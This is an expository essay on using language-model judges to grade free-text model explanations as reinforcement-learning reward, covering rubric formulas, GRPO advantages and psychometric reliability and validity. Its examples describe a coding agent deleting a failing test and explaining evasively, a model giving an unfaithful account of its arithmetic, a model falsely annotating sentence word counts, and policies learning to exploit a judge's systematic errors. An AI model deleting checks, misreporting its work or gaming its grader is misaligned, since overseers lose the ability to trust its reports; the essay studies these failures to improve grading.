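# Grading open-ended model explanations reliably enough to use as reward

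## What is being graded, and how a grade becomes a reward

People often ask large language models why they gave an answer, how they reasoned, or what they did while writing software or carrying out a long task. An explanation is the free text the model writes in reply. Someone deciding whether to trust a diagnosis or undo a change to a program may have little other information.

Developers can use reinforcement learning to train a model to write better explanations. The model being trained (the policy) writes several attempts, each attempt receives a number (the reward), and the training procedure adjusts the model to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. For explanations, the reward usually comes from a second language model, the judge, which reads the text and scores it for meaning. The training procedure has no other measure of an explanation's quality, so if the judge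 gives undeserved credit, the policy can learn to write explanations that earn it.

### Why an explanation has no answer key

In mathematics, the reward is easy to compute. The training data include the right answer to each problem, and a program extracts the final answer from the policy's reply. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) defines the reward as 1 if the two answers are equivalent and 0 otherwise. RLVR stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In programming, a suite of tests replaces the answer key.

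Matching checks only the final answer, though. Two students can both reach x = 4, one by a valid argument and the other by two errors that cancel. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) points out that grading the whole solution depends on logical validity, missing intermediate steps and fine decisions about partial credit. So even in mathematics, a person or model has to read the solution if the working counts toward the grade.

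An open-ended explanation has no final answer that a program can extract and check. Comparing its wording with a reference explanation is unreliable. "The test failed on a leap year" and "29 February broke it" mean much the same but share almost no words, while "The test never failed on a leap year" means the opposite of the first sentence and differs from it by one word. A program that compares strings will get both pairs wrong. Nobody can write the reference in advance, either, when the correct explanation depends on what the model did, such as why it deleted a file. *Grad2Reward* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that verification needs known answers and so does not carry over directly to open-ended tasks such as medical consultation. Grading explanations therefore requires a human or machine that can judge meaning, and human markers are too slow and expensive to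 score every attempt in a training run.

### Three things a grade might measure

A judge told to reward "good" explanations could be grading any of several qualities. An explanation is correct if its statements about the subject are true. It is useful if it enables the reader to do what they wanted to do. It is faithful if it names the factors that actually produced the model's answer or action.

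Even for very simple problems, a model can explain a correct method that isn't the one it used. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model from Anthropic, answers 95 when a user asks for 36 + 59. When the user asks how it got there, it replies that it added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. Tracing the computation inside the model shows that one pathway estimates the rough size of the sum, another computes the last digit (a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 must end in 5), and the two combine to give 95. The explanation is correct as arithmetic, and a child could learn to add from it, but it is wrong as an account of what the model did. A faithful explanation would have described the rough estimate and the last digit, which wouldn't help the child but would be very useful to an engineer trying to predict which sums the model will get wrong.

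A judge that sees only the text would presumably give the carry-the-1 explanation full marks. It can check the arithmetic and assess whether the explanation would satisfy a reader, but it can't tell a true account of the model's process from a plausible one without outside evidence, such as how the model behaves when someone changes its input.

One approach is to reward honesty separately. In *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, Barak, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) note that response quality combines correctness, completeness, honesty, style and more. They therefore have the model write a second output, a "confession", whose reward depends only on honesty and does not affect the reward for the main answer. In one example, the user wanted a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote "(12)" and "(18)" after its sentences without matching those counts,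 then reported in its confession that it had not met the constraint.

An honest explanation can still be unfaithful. Barak and colleagues found that models more often fail to confess a fault when it came from confusion than when it was intentional, and the addition story looks more like confusion than lying.

### Ways to elicit a score

The simplest method is a holistic rating. The judge sees the question and the reply and gives a score from 1 to 10, which a program rescales to between 0 and 1. This method leaves no record of what the judge considered or how heavily it weighted each factor.

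A reference answer gives the judge a more specific standard. An expert or a stronger model writes a good reply beforehand, and the judge rates the policy's reply against it. This works well when good replies resemble one another. When the policy is explaining its own conduct, whoever writes the reference has to know what the policy did.

Judges can also compare replies in pairs. *EvoRS* (2026) lists the forms the result can take: a winner, a probability that one reply is better, or a win rate, which is the share of its comparisons that a reply wins. The argument for pairs is that scores for single replies may be poorly calibrated, because what the judge counts as a 7 may shift from one question to the next. *Open Rubric System* (2026) makes this objection and proposes comparing two replies criterion by criterion instead. The drawback is the number of comparisons, since sixteen replies to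 one question make 120 pairs.

The remaining method is a rubric, a list of weighted statements, called criteria, that describe a good answer. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) uses a scale from educational assessment to sort rubrics by how finely they divide quality. A holistic rubric yields one overall judgment, an analytic rubric yields a separate score for each dimension, and an atomic rubric lists statements that the judge marks yes or no. Reinforcement learning usually uses atomic rubrics.

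*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports the most direct comparison of these methods, though it leaves out pairwise comparison. A strong language model wrote a rubric of 7 to 20 items for each training question, usually with access to a reference answer, and labelled each item as essential, important, optional or a pitfall. The judge, GPT-4o-mini, either marked each item separately, with a fixed formula combining the marks, or read the whole rubric and gave one rating from 1 to 10. The single rating did better overall, though item-by-item marking is easier to inspect.

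In one experiment, researchers trained on medical conversations from HealthBench, a benchmark with physician-written rubrics, and tested on 1,000 held-out conversations. Training on holistic ratings alone gave a score of 23.9%. Ratings against a reference answer gave 31.7%, and a rubric that a model wrote using the reference gave 35.9%. When the model wrote the rubric without the reference, the score was 32.0%. Adding a reference answer to the ratings therefore gave roughly two thirds of the total improvement, and the rubric added about four points more. HealthBench also scores by rubric, which presumably favors a policy trained on rubrics. On GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test that doesn't use rubrics, the best rubric method beat holistic ratings by up to 7% in relative terms. Using one list of generic criteria for every question did worse than using rubrics written for each question.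 This matters for grading explanations because developers would be tempted to write generic criteria such as "is clear and honest".

Even with a fixed rubric, there are smaller choices about how the judge applies it. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) varied whether the judge answers true or false or scores each criterion from 0 to 10, whether it writes a critique before its verdict, after it or not at all, and whether it grades the criteria one by one or all together. Policies trained on 0-to-10 scores did better in 10 of 16 matched comparisons, and a verdict followed by a critique gave the best policy in 12 of 16 settings. Many of the gaps are no bigger than the spread between repeated runs, so these look like only reasonable defaults.

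### The rubric reward

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) computes the reward from the judge's mark on each criterion. Each criterion *k* has a weight *w*, positive for something a good reply contains and negative for a fault. The mark *g* is 1 if the judge finds the criterion met and 0 otherwise.

$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_k>0} w_k\, g_k \;+\; \sum_{w_k<0} |w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

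The score is a fraction between 0 and 1. Its numerator is the sum of the positive weights for the criteria the reply meets, plus the size of each negative weight whose fault is absent. Its denominator is the sum of the absolute values of all the weights. Gunjal and colleagues note that matching a maths answer is the special case of a single criterion with weight 1.

Suppose a coding agent changes the refund code in a billing program. A test of refund rounding then fails, and the agent deletes the test because it cannot get it to pass. The user asks why it deleted the test, and a rubric is used to grade the reply. The rubric gives +5 for naming the file, +5 for stating the real reason, +3 for saying what is now unchecked, and −4 for claiming a check that the agent did not make. The absolute values of the weights sum to 17.

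| Reply | Sum | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Names the file, states the reason, says what is unchecked, no false claim | 5 + 5 + 3 + 4 | 1.00 |
| Names the file, states the reason, no false claim | 5 + 5 + 4 | 0.82 |
| Names the file only, no false claim | 5 + 4 | 0.53 |
| Names the file only, claims a check it did not make | 5 | 0.29 |
| Says nothing of substance | 4 | 0.24 |

Suppose the agent replies that the test was in test_billing.py and did not fit the code as it now stands. The reply is evasive, but it names the file and makes no false claim, so it deserves 9/17, or 0.53. A judge that knows how such cases usually go may infer from "did not fit the code" that the test was failing and the agent wanted it gone. That inference is correct, but the reply never said so. If the judge credits the criterion anyway, the reward rises to 14/17, or 0.82, the same as for a reply that admitted the reason.

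The rubric also mixes the three targets. Naming the file concerns correct content, saying what is now unchecked mostly serves the reader, and giving the real reason concerns faithfulness. A reply that gives the file, the consequence and a wrong reason still scores 12/17, or 0.71. The judge can grade the stated reason properly only if it has access to the real one. In *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning*, Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues give their judge scientific and technical documents that the policy never sees. The equivalent here would be the log of the agent's commands and the test results, which would confirm the file and disprove the false claim. They would support the reason without quite proving it.

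Other papers write the formula differently. Gunjal and colleagues phrase each pitfall in the positive ("the response avoids misinformation") and give it a positive weight, which produces the same score. Zhang and colleagues subtract the weight of any fault that is present and divide by the positive weights alone, so the evasive reply would score 5/13, or 0.38, and a bad enough reply could score below zero. For a given rubric, each version is a linear function of the other. Here, multiplying Zhang's score by 13, adding 4 and dividing by 17 gives Gunjal's. The difference disappears under the training method that most of this work uses.

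### From reward to advantage

That method is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for training on maths problems. The policy writes a group of replies to the same question, the judge scores them all, and each reply's advantage is its reward minus the group mean, divided by the group standard deviation:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

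A positive advantage makes the reply more likely in future, and a negative one makes it less likely. The reward here comes at the end of the reply, so every token (a word or piece of a word) gets the same advantage, and the update does not single out the phrase that earned the reward. *DeepSeekMath* uses groups of 64 replies per question, Gunjal and colleagues use 16, and Zhang and colleagues use 8.

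Now put the evasive reply in a group of four. The other three are just as evasive, and the judge grades them correctly at 0.53. The mean is 0.603 and the standard deviation 0.127. The reply that the judge misread gets an advantage of +1.73, and the others get −0.58 each. With correct grading all four would have tied and the policy would have learned nothing from the question. As it is, the whole lesson comes from the judge's mistake, and what it reinforces is whatever set that reply apart, most likely wording that hints at a reason without giving one. (These figures divide by four inside the standard deviation. Dividing by three, the other common convention, gives +1.50 and −0.50; *OR Else* (2026) notes that the estimate depends on this choice as well as on group size.)

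The size of the mistake does not affect the advantage. If the judge had wrongly credited the 3-point criterion instead of the 5-point one, the advantage would still be +1.73, because the standard deviation shrinks along with the gap. When one reply in a group of *G* outscores the rest and the rest are tied, its advantage is √(*G* − 1), whatever the margin. In a group of sixteen, that is 3.87. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the same effect, noting that when nearly all the answers to a question score alike, the standard deviation is small and the advantages are large.

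An error that affects every reply equally does no such damage. If the judge infers the reason in all four replies, all four get 0.82, the deviation and every advantage are zero (implementations add a tiny constant to avoid dividing by zero), and the policy does not change. A judge can be far too lenient on a question and still rank the replies to it correctly, so the dangerous errors are those that only some wordings trigger.

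A good reply in the group only partly offsets the misreading. If a full and honest reply that scores 1.00 replaces one of the three correctly graded replies, correct grading would give the honest reply +1.73 and each evasive reply −0.58. With the same misreading as before, the honest reply gets +1.39 and the misread one gets +0.51, so training reinforces both honesty and evasion.

Such misreadings are common enough to worry about. Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 cases in which a judge newly credited a criterion during training and a panel of three stronger models unanimously rejected it. In 17.9% of these cases, the reply never stated the required claim and the judge inferred it from context. The researchers also measured how often various judges give undeserved credit, as determined by the panel's majority vote. On medical questions, undeserved credits made up 4.8% of all verdicts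 for GPT-OSS-120B, 10.3% for GPT-4o-mini and 37.1% for Qwen3-30B-A3B. With sixteen replies and ten criteria, each question needs 160 verdicts, so even the best of these three judges would give about eight undeserved credits per question. The panel also consists of language models, so it may share some of the judges' tendencies.

### Automated short-answer grading

Schools and examination boards faced much of this problem earlier. Automated short-answer grading uses a computer to score student answers, from a phrase to a few sentences long, for content rather than style. *S-GRADES* (Seuti and Ray Choudhury, 2026) distinguishes it from automated essay scoring, which looks at coherence and argument. Early systems searched for keywords and hand-written patterns. Later ones trained classifiers on answers that human markers had already scored, and the classifiers learned which words went with which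 mark. Others measured how similar a new answer was to marked answers or to a teacher's model answer, at first by comparing words and later with neural networks that place sentences of similar meaning close together. The most recent systems prompt a general language model with the question, the rubric and perhaps a few marked examples, which makes them the same kind of system as a judge in reinforcement learning.

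Much of the research uses one public data set, ASAP-SAS, from a 2012 competition. The William and Flora Hewlett Foundation sponsored a $100,000 prize on Kaggle for programs that could score answers of under 150 words, according to Getting Smart's *Hewlett Foundation Launches Prize for Short Answer Scoring*. The data cover ten questions in science, biology and English, with about 2,200 answers to each from US high school students. Two human markers scored the answers from 0 to 2 or from 0 to 3, depending on the question. Features as crude as the presence of particular words predicted the marks well. This makes grading easier, but it also helps students who have learned which words earn marks without learning what they mean. Examination boards have spent decades scoring free text from people who gain by fooling the scorer. They have had to work out how to compare automated graders with human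 markers, how to recognise cheating and when to pass an answer to a person. A policy is in much the same position as those students, except that it makes many thousands of attempts and gets a score for each. The evidence from schools is mainly about whether the content is correct, since an examiner who asks why leaves change colour does not need to know how the student came to write the answer.

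## Theory: what reliability and validity mean when a score is optimised

Reliability is how far a score stays the same when something that shouldn't matter changes, such as who marks the answer. Validity is how far the score reflects the quality its designers want to measure. Examiners and psychologists developed both ideas for people who sit a test once or twice. Training adjusts a policy after every batch of scores, so an error that hardly matters in an examination can determine what the policy learns.

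### True score and error

Classical test theory treats an observed score *X* as the sum of a true score and an error:

$$X = T + E$$

"True" is a technical term here, and a misleading one. For human marking, Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues (2023) define it in *Exploration of the Proportional Reduction in Mean-Squared Error for Evaluating Automated Scores* as the average mark that human markers would give a particular answer. The error is the gap between one marker's score and that average, so it has a mean of zero by definition. Reliability is the share of the variance in observed scores that comes from true scores:

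$$\text{reliability} = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(T)}{\mathrm{Var}(T)+\mathrm{Var}(E)}$$

This formula does not include the score an answer deserves. If every marker overrates long explanations by the same amount, that error is part of *T*, so reliability can be 1 even though the scores are wrong in the same way every time.

The ratio also depends on how much the answers vary. Work from a mix of strong and weak students has a large Var(*T*), so small marking errors barely lower the ratio. Sixteen replies by one policy to one question are presumably much more alike, so a judge that makes errors of the same size will be less reliable on them. Reliability measured on a varied set of answers can therefore overstate how reliably a judge separates near-identical ones.

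### Splitting the error into its sources

Brennan (1992), in *Generalizability Theory*, objects that classical theory puts every cause of error into one term. Generalizability theory gives each cause, such as the marker, the question or the occasion, its own term. The National Council on Measurement in Education's *Introduction to Generalizability Theory* (2025) writes this as *X* = *T* + *E*₁ + *E*₂ + …

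Averaging marks reduces an error only if whatever causes the error varies between the marks. In Brennan's invented example, students write essays on several topics and every rater marks every essay. The variance of a single mark has six components: 0.25 from differences between students, 0.06 from topics of unequal difficulty, 0.02 from raters of unequal strictness, 0.15 from students doing better on some topics than on others, 0.04 from raters ranking the students differently, and 0.12 from everything else. Suppose the budget allows six marks per student. Three topics with two raters give a reliability of 0.74 for ranking the students. One topic with six raters gives only 0.59, because extra raters can't show how a student would have done on a different topic.

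Brennan also distinguishes ranking students from comparing them with a fixed standard. A strict rater lowers everybody's mark, which matters if there is a pass mark but doesn't change the ranking. The design with three topics and two raters has a coefficient of 0.74 for ranking and 0.68 for comparison with a fixed standard. GRPO subtracts the group's average score, so it falls under ranking.

Sunkavalli (2026) applied the theory to language models in *LLM Judges as Raters*. Twelve judges scored 977 Brazilian practice essays three times each, on a scale from 0 to 1,000. The variance in the scores was as follows.

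| Source of variance | Share | Can it change the ranking of answers to one question? | Does asking the same judge again reduce it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essays differ in ways the judges agree on | 56.7% | Yes | No |
| Judges differ in severity | 16.7% | No | No |
| Particular judges favor particular essays | 14.3% | Yes | No |
| One judge scores one essay differently on another run | 7.8% | Yes | Yes |
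| Essay questions differ | 3.5% | No | No |
| Particular judges favor answers to particular questions | 1.0% | No | No |

For ranking essays on one question, these figures imply a reliability of 0.72 for one call to one judge. Calling the same judge repeatedly can raise it to 0.80 at most, while one call to each of four judges gives 0.91. The 56.7% includes any mistakes that all the judges share, as well as real differences in quality.

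### Validity and two ways to lose it

*Validity of Psychological Assessment* (Messick, 1995) gives the usual account of how a valid-looking score goes wrong. A test can measure too little of the construct, the quality its designers care about, and Messick calls this construct underrepresentation. A rubric for the deleted-test explanation underrepresents faithfulness if it requires the file name and the consequence but not the reason.

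A test can also measure something besides the construct, which is called construct-irrelevant variance. It can make a test unfairly hard, as when a science exam requires advanced reading skills, or unfairly easy, as when clues in the task let people answer correctly without the knowledge. The agent whose vague reply earned credit for a reason it never stated benefited from the easy kind. Messick describes construct-irrelevant variance as including "excess reliable variance". Because this variance is reliable, making the scores more consistent doesn't remove it.

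These two failures should affect a policy differently. If the reward leaves out part of the construct, training does not protect that part, and the policy may drop it whenever that makes the rest easier. If the reward includes something irrelevant, training pushes the policy to produce more of it.

It isn't always obvious what counts as irrelevant. Messick notes that skill in communicating mathematics might contaminate a test of mathematical knowledge, yet it is part of the broader ability that US mathematics teachers call "mathematical power". Similarly, clarity in an explanation belongs in a score for usefulness, but in a score for faithfulness it would give extra marks to a model that clearly says it carried the 1 when it didn't.

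The main professional guidance is the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, a joint product of the American Educational Research Association, the American Psychological Association and the National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME, *Testing Standards*). The *Validity* chapter of the 2014 edition treats validity as a property of a particular use of a score, rather than of the test in general. Evidence that a mathematics test places students in the right course doesn't justify using it to evaluate their teachers. Similarly, evidence that a judge ranks finished chatbots well doesn't establish that its scores can be used as reward to train one.

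The chapter treats validation as building and testing an argument, an approach that the psychometrician Michael Kane developed. The developer says what the score should mean, lists the claims on which that meaning depends, and looks for evidence on each. Strong evidence for one claim does not make up for missing evidence on another. With explanations, one claim would be that the judge credits a reason only if the reply states it. Another would be that this still holds for the replies the policy writes late in training. An agreement study done before training can support the first claim but not the second, because those later replies don't exist yet.

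### A grader that passes the usual test

Testing programmes mostly decide whether an automated grader is good enough by comparing its scores with those of human markers, and quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) is the usual statistic. Let *O* be the number of answers with human score *i* and machine score *j*, and let *E* be the number that would fall there by chance if each scorer kept the same totals. With *k* possible scores, each answer has a weight of ((*i* − *j*)/(*k* − 1))², which is zero when the two scores match. Multiplying every *O* by its weight and adding up the results gives the observed disagreement, and doing the same with *E* gives the expected disagreement. Then

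$$\mathrm{QWK} = 1-\frac{\text{observed disagreement}}{\text{expected disagreement}}$$

Quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) squares the gap between two scores, so a two-point disagreement counts four times as much as a one-point disagreement. Hardy (2026), in *Autoscoring Anticlimax*, calls QWK a reliability-style measure that also measures accuracy when one of the two scorers is human. Using it to measure accuracy assumes the human marks are right.

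Here are 100 invented answers scored from 0 to 2.

| | Machine 0 | Machine 1 | Machine 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human 0 | 20 | 10 | 0 | 30 |
| Human 1 | 5 | 30 | 5 | 40 |
| Human 2 | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Total | 25 | 50 | 25 | 100 |

The scorers agree exactly on 70 answers. On the other 30, their scores differ by one point, which has a weight of ¼, so the observed disagreement is 30 × ¼ = 7.5. The count expected by chance in each cell is the row total times the column total, divided by 100. The cell for human 0 and machine 1, for example, gets 30 × 50 / 100 = 15. The expected counts add up to 50 in the four cells where the scores differ by one point and 15 in the two cells where they differ by two, so the expected disagreement is 50 × ¼ + 15 × 1 = 27.5. QWK is 1 − 7.5/27.5, or 0.73.

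That is good enough by the rule most programmes use. It comes from Williamson, Xi and Breyer, in *A Framework for Evaluation and Use of Automated Scoring* (2012), which gives guidelines for automated scores that complement human ones in high-stakes tests. Casabianca and colleagues list the thresholds that testing programmes took from it:

- QWK or the correlation between human and machine scores should be at least 0.70.
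- QWK between human and machine should be less than 0.10 below QWK between two humans.
- The standardized mean difference, which is the gap between average machine and human scores divided by their standard deviation, should be less than 0.15.

In the invented table both averages are 1, so the mean difference is zero. The grader would also pass the comparison with a second human if the QWK between the two humans was below about 0.83. According to the Texas Education Agency's *2024 STAAR Hybrid Scoring Study*, Texas used these thresholds in spring 2024 to flag poorly performing questions in a programme that scored about 9.7 million answers.

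There is little reasoning behind the choice of 0.70. A correlation of 0.70 means the automated score accounts for roughly half the variance in the human scores. Liu, Brew and colleagues (2014), in *Automated Scoring of Constructed-Response Science Items*, called the choice of kappa thresholds "rather arbitrary" and used a more lenient scale for their own low-stakes questions. Casabianca and colleagues found a question on which the automated grader had a QWK of 0.86 and a mean difference of 0.01, but predicted the human true score with only a quarter less error than guessing the average every time.

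The machine gave a point to ten of the 30 answers that the human scored 0. In an ordinary exam this is a nuisance. A student who knows nothing has a one-in-three chance of an undeserved point on each question, can do nothing to improve those odds, and over a long exam gains about as many as any other such student.

Suppose, though, that the ten answers share some feature, such as repeating the wording of the question. If a policy sometimes writes this way, its worthless answers will score higher when it does, and training will make it do so more often. Once all 30 worthless answers repeat the question, they all get a point. Exact agreement falls to 50%, the mean difference rises to 0.30 and QWK falls to 0.44. The grader has not changed, but the original QWK of 0.73 described how it performed on a particular set of answers, which training has since replaced.

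### Noise, bias and the direction of training

The difference between the unlucky student and the policy can be put in terms of the gradient, the direction in which training adjusts the policy. Write the reward for a reply *y* as

$$r(y) = q(y) + b(y) + \varepsilon$$

where *q* is the quality the developer wants, *b* is the judge's average error on that reply, and *ε* is noise that has a mean of zero for every reply. The simplest form of policy-gradient training follows

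$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}[r] = \mathbb{E}\big[r(y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y)\big]$$

in which *π* is the probability that the policy writes *y*, and *θ* stands for the policy's adjustable parameters. Each reply pulls the policy toward writing that reply again, in proportion to its reward.

For any given reply, noise averages to zero, so it only adds scatter to the gradient estimate, and this shrinks as the number of replies grows. The bias term averages to ∇E[*b*], the direction that most increases the judge's average overrating. This is zero if *b* is the same for every reply, as in the earlier case where the judge inferred the reason in all four replies, but not if *b* depends on something the policy can control. In that case, using more replies only estimates that direction more precisely.

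Suppose a policy uses a certain phrase in 10% of its replies. The phrase makes a reply worse by 0.1, but the judge overrates replies that contain it by 0.2, so they score 0.1 higher than they would without it. Let *θ* be the log-odds of using the phrase. The gradient of the expected score with respect to *θ* is 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.009, which favours the phrase. With an accurate judge, it would be −0.009. Now add random noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 to every score. If the developer estimates the gradient from 100 replies, the noise adds a typical error of 0.009, which is as large as the gradient itself, so some updates will make the phrase less likely. With 10,000 replies, the typical error from noise falls to 0.0009, but the judge's bias remains, so the policy moves steadily toward the phrase.

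*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of errors in automatic rewards, draws the same line for right-or-wrong scoring. An error is random if, once the correct verdict is fixed, it doesn't depend on the question or the reply. It is systematic if it depends on a property of the reply, such as its format or a keyword, and a policy can learn to trigger only systematic errors. If the judge wrongly passes a share *ρ*⁺ of bad replies and wrongly fails a share *ρ*⁻ of good ones, both at random, the average gap in reward between good and bad replies shrinks by the factor

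$$J = 1-\rho^+-\rho^-$$

A judge that passes 30% of bad replies and fails 10% of good ones has a *J* of 0.6. These errors weaken the training signal, but training still favors good replies. At *J* = 0 there is no signal, and below zero training favors bad replies.

### Where the argument is too simple

*Checking the Checkers* notes that the factor *J* is exact when training only subtracts the mean. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, which can let noise that is unbiased on average push training in a consistent direction.

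Suppose every reply in a group of four deserves 0.5. Three are in a plain style and get exactly 0.5. The fourth is in a style that the judge scores erratically, at 0.6 four times out of five and 0.1 otherwise. Its average score is 0.5, so the judge has no bias toward it. But GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, so when the other three replies are tied, the fourth reply's advantage depends only on whether it scores above or below them. It gets +1.73 four times out of five and −1.73 otherwise, an average of +1.04. GRPO would therefore train the policy toward a style that the judge usually overrates slightly and occasionally underrates badly. Without the division, the average advantage would be zero.

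Ties cause a related problem. A little random noise gives equally good replies slightly different scores, and the division turns these gaps into an update of normal size. If the noise has the same distribution for every reply, these updates have no consistent direction, but they are as big as those from real differences. They presumably make up more of the training as the policy's replies become more similar.

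We also have little reason to expect zero-mean noise from a judge that answers yes or no. The judge can only err upward on a criterion that the reply fails, and only downward on one that it meets. These errors don't change the direction of training if their rates are the same for every kind of reply, but the rates may differ. Suppose a judge credits 30% of vague replies that deserve nothing, but only 5% of plainly wrong ones. No single verdict is predictable and the errors may look random, yet the vague replies receive six times as much reward on average as the wrong ones. In the terms of the formula, that difference is bias, and a developer who checked only whether individual mistakes looked random would miss it.

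### Why repeatable scores are not independent evidence

The easiest way to test a judge is to run it twice and check whether the scores match. Other easy tests use a reliability statistic from education that doesn't need correct marks for comparison. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, shows why neither kind of test measures how good the judge is.

Zhu assembled 210 short answers to 15 science questions from prepared sentences. Each question had a checklist of ten points. For each point, an answer contained the matching sentence, contained a distractor on the same topic, or left the point out, so Zhu knew the correct verdict in advance. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, judged every point. It returned usable verdicts on 180 answers, and 4.72% of those verdicts were wrong. Zhu then computed three statistics on the judge's verdicts and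 again on the correct ones.

| Statistic | What it measures | Judge's verdicts | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| KR-20 | How consistently the checklist points rank the answers | 0.522 | 0.523 |
| Φ(λ), pass mark of 5 | How far answers lie from the pass mark, relative to error | 0.600 | 0.543 |
| Livingston–Lewis accuracy, pass mark of 5 | Whether a pass or fail would survive a different sample of points | 0.812 | 0.781 |

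A scorer that never makes a mistake gets about the same values as the judge on the three statistics, and lower values on two of them. Yet the judge's pass-or-fail decisions at that mark were right 92.8% of the time, which no one could guess from the statistics. As Brennan's framework would suggest, this is because nothing about the scorer varies when there is one judge and one set of instructions, so the judge's errors are counted as part of the differences between answers and between checklist points. In simulations, Zhu held the judge's error rate at 4.72% and changed only how much the answers differed in quality, and KR-20 went from 0.01 to 0.68. Doubling the error rate from 10% to 20% while widening the spread of answer quality left KR-20 almost unchanged, at 0.451 and 0.457.

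Running the judge again doesn't fix this. In an earlier pilot with 20 answers, the judge gave identical scores both times, for a perfect coefficient of 1.000. Zhu points out that the coefficient would be 1.000 whatever the quality of the judge. A second run uses the same model and the same instructions, so a misreading that comes from the model is likely to come back. If each run's error has variance *σ*² and the errors on two runs have a correlation of *c*, the variance of the average over *n* runs is

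$$\sigma^2\left(c+\frac{1-c}{n}\right)$$

Averaging a hundred runs cuts the variance to a hundredth if *c* = 0 but doesn't reduce it at all if *c* = 1. Sunkavalli also concludes from the essay data that averaging repeated calls makes a score more stable but not more accurate.

When a judge's score is used as a reward, a repeatable false positive does more harm than wasting a check, because the model can learn to trigger it. Training only weakly reinforces a phrase that occasionally earns undeserved credit, but it reinforces a phrase that earns it every time as if the rubric had asked for it.

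Zhu's data suggest that real errors are learnable, because the judge's errors clustered. Three of the 13 questions with usable verdicts accounted for 46 of the 85 errors, and five of the 130 checklist lines accounted for 25. Overall, the judge accepted 10.4% of missing points and rejected only 0.1% of those present. If those errors were random, *J* would be about 0.9 and training would lose a tenth of its signal, which seems minor. In one case, an answer about refrigerators said that expansion cools the refrigerant, and the judge credited it with describing an expansion valve, which it had not mentioned. This is much like crediting the coding agent with a reason it only hinted at.

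Zhu advises comparing the judge with correct verdicts and reporting wrongful acceptances and rejections for each checklist line. Without correct verdicts, a developer can at least reword the judge's instructions and measure how much the scores move. This works even on a judge that gives the same score every time under one wording, although three wordings give only a rough estimate. Rewording can't expose a mistake that the judge makes under every wording, so it is a poor substitute for correct verdicts. The study used one judge, and the answers it graded repeated the checklist sentences word for word, so free-form explanations would probably produce an error rate above 4.72%.

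### What the theory predicts

If this account is right, random errors should slow training without changing its direction, unless they are so frequent that no signal remains. Systematic errors should grow during training, with false positives making up a rising share of the policy's own replies even though the judge has not changed. The judge's scores should also keep rising after an independent measure of quality has levelled off or begun to fall. Calling the same judge repeatedly should not prevent this, and using several different judges should help only to the extent that they make different mistakes.

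The theory doesn't predict whether a policy will find a given weakness. In the example above, the push toward the phrase was proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is how often the policy already uses it. This is 0.09 if the policy uses the phrase in 10% of replies, but only about 0.00001 if it uses it in one reply in 100,000. In the second case, training might end before the phrase had ever earned a reward. A policy may therefore never exploit a loophole that an auditor finds easily, but may immediately exploit one that rewards a habit it already has, such as vagueness.

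Algebra also cannot show which errors real judges make, or whether a policy rewarded for a mistake on one question will exploit the same mistake on others. Some experiments exclude exploitable errors by design. *Rate or Fate?* (2026), for instance, trains on Python problems and flips correct verdicts at random, regardless of what the program looks like. That tests the prediction about noise but gives the policy nothing to exploit. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) finds that the judge errors that generalise to the policy are wrongful rejections that follow a pattern. The theory predicts that patterned errors are the harmful kind, but these came from a judge that was too harsh, whereas most of the worry about explanations is that judges are too generous.

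## Agreement studies: automated graders against human markers

Most of the evidence on how accurately machines grade free text comes from agreement studies in schools and universities, which compare an automated grader's scores with human markers' scores for the same answers. If two people marked every answer independently, their agreement with each other gives a standard for judging the automated grader.

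A study like this estimates a grader's average accuracy on the kind of answers in the sample. The students usually wrote for a teacher or an examining board, so they had no reason to tailor their wording to a machine. As in the invented QWK example, this average may not hold once training changes the answers, and it doesn't show whether the grader's mistakes share a feature that a policy could learn.

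### 890 results on ten questions

Hardy looked for every study that had used a pretrained language model to score ASAP-SAS, the data set from the 2012 competition. Eight studies qualified and gave 890 results, each the QWK of one model in one configuration on one of the ten questions. Of 75 studies that had tested such a model on the data in some form, 65 either did not report QWK or did not cover all ten questions. Hardy adds that researchers who reported only some questions tended to leave out the ones that language models grade least accurately, so the published results probably overstate how well the graders perform.

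A plain average of the 890 results would mislead, because a badly run study lowers every result it contributes and a hard question lowers results in every study. Hardy therefore used a mixed-effects model. This is a regression that estimates the effect of general features, such as a model's size, while giving each language model, study and training method its own adjustment on each question *q*:

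$$\operatorname{atanh}(\mathrm{QWK}) = \beta \cdot x + u_{\text{model},q} + u_{\text{study},q} + u_{\text{training},q} + \varepsilon$$

The features *x* include the type of language model, its size, how it splits words into tokens, whether the question tests reading comprehension, and how well two human markers agreed on that question.

The largest difference was between encoders and decoder-only models, with decoder-only models doing worse by 0.37 (95% interval 0.14 to 0.58). Encoders such as BERT process an answer in both directions at once and usually output a score directly. Decoder-only models such as GPT, the type used for nearly all judges in reinforcement learning, process text from left to right and write their output one token at a time.

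The regression uses a transformed QWK, which stretches the scale near 1, and 0.37 is the coefficient converted back on its own, so it isn't the drop in QWK from encoders to decoders. That drop depends on the encoder's score. If an encoder scored 0.77, the matching decoder would score about 0.56, which is 0.21 lower.

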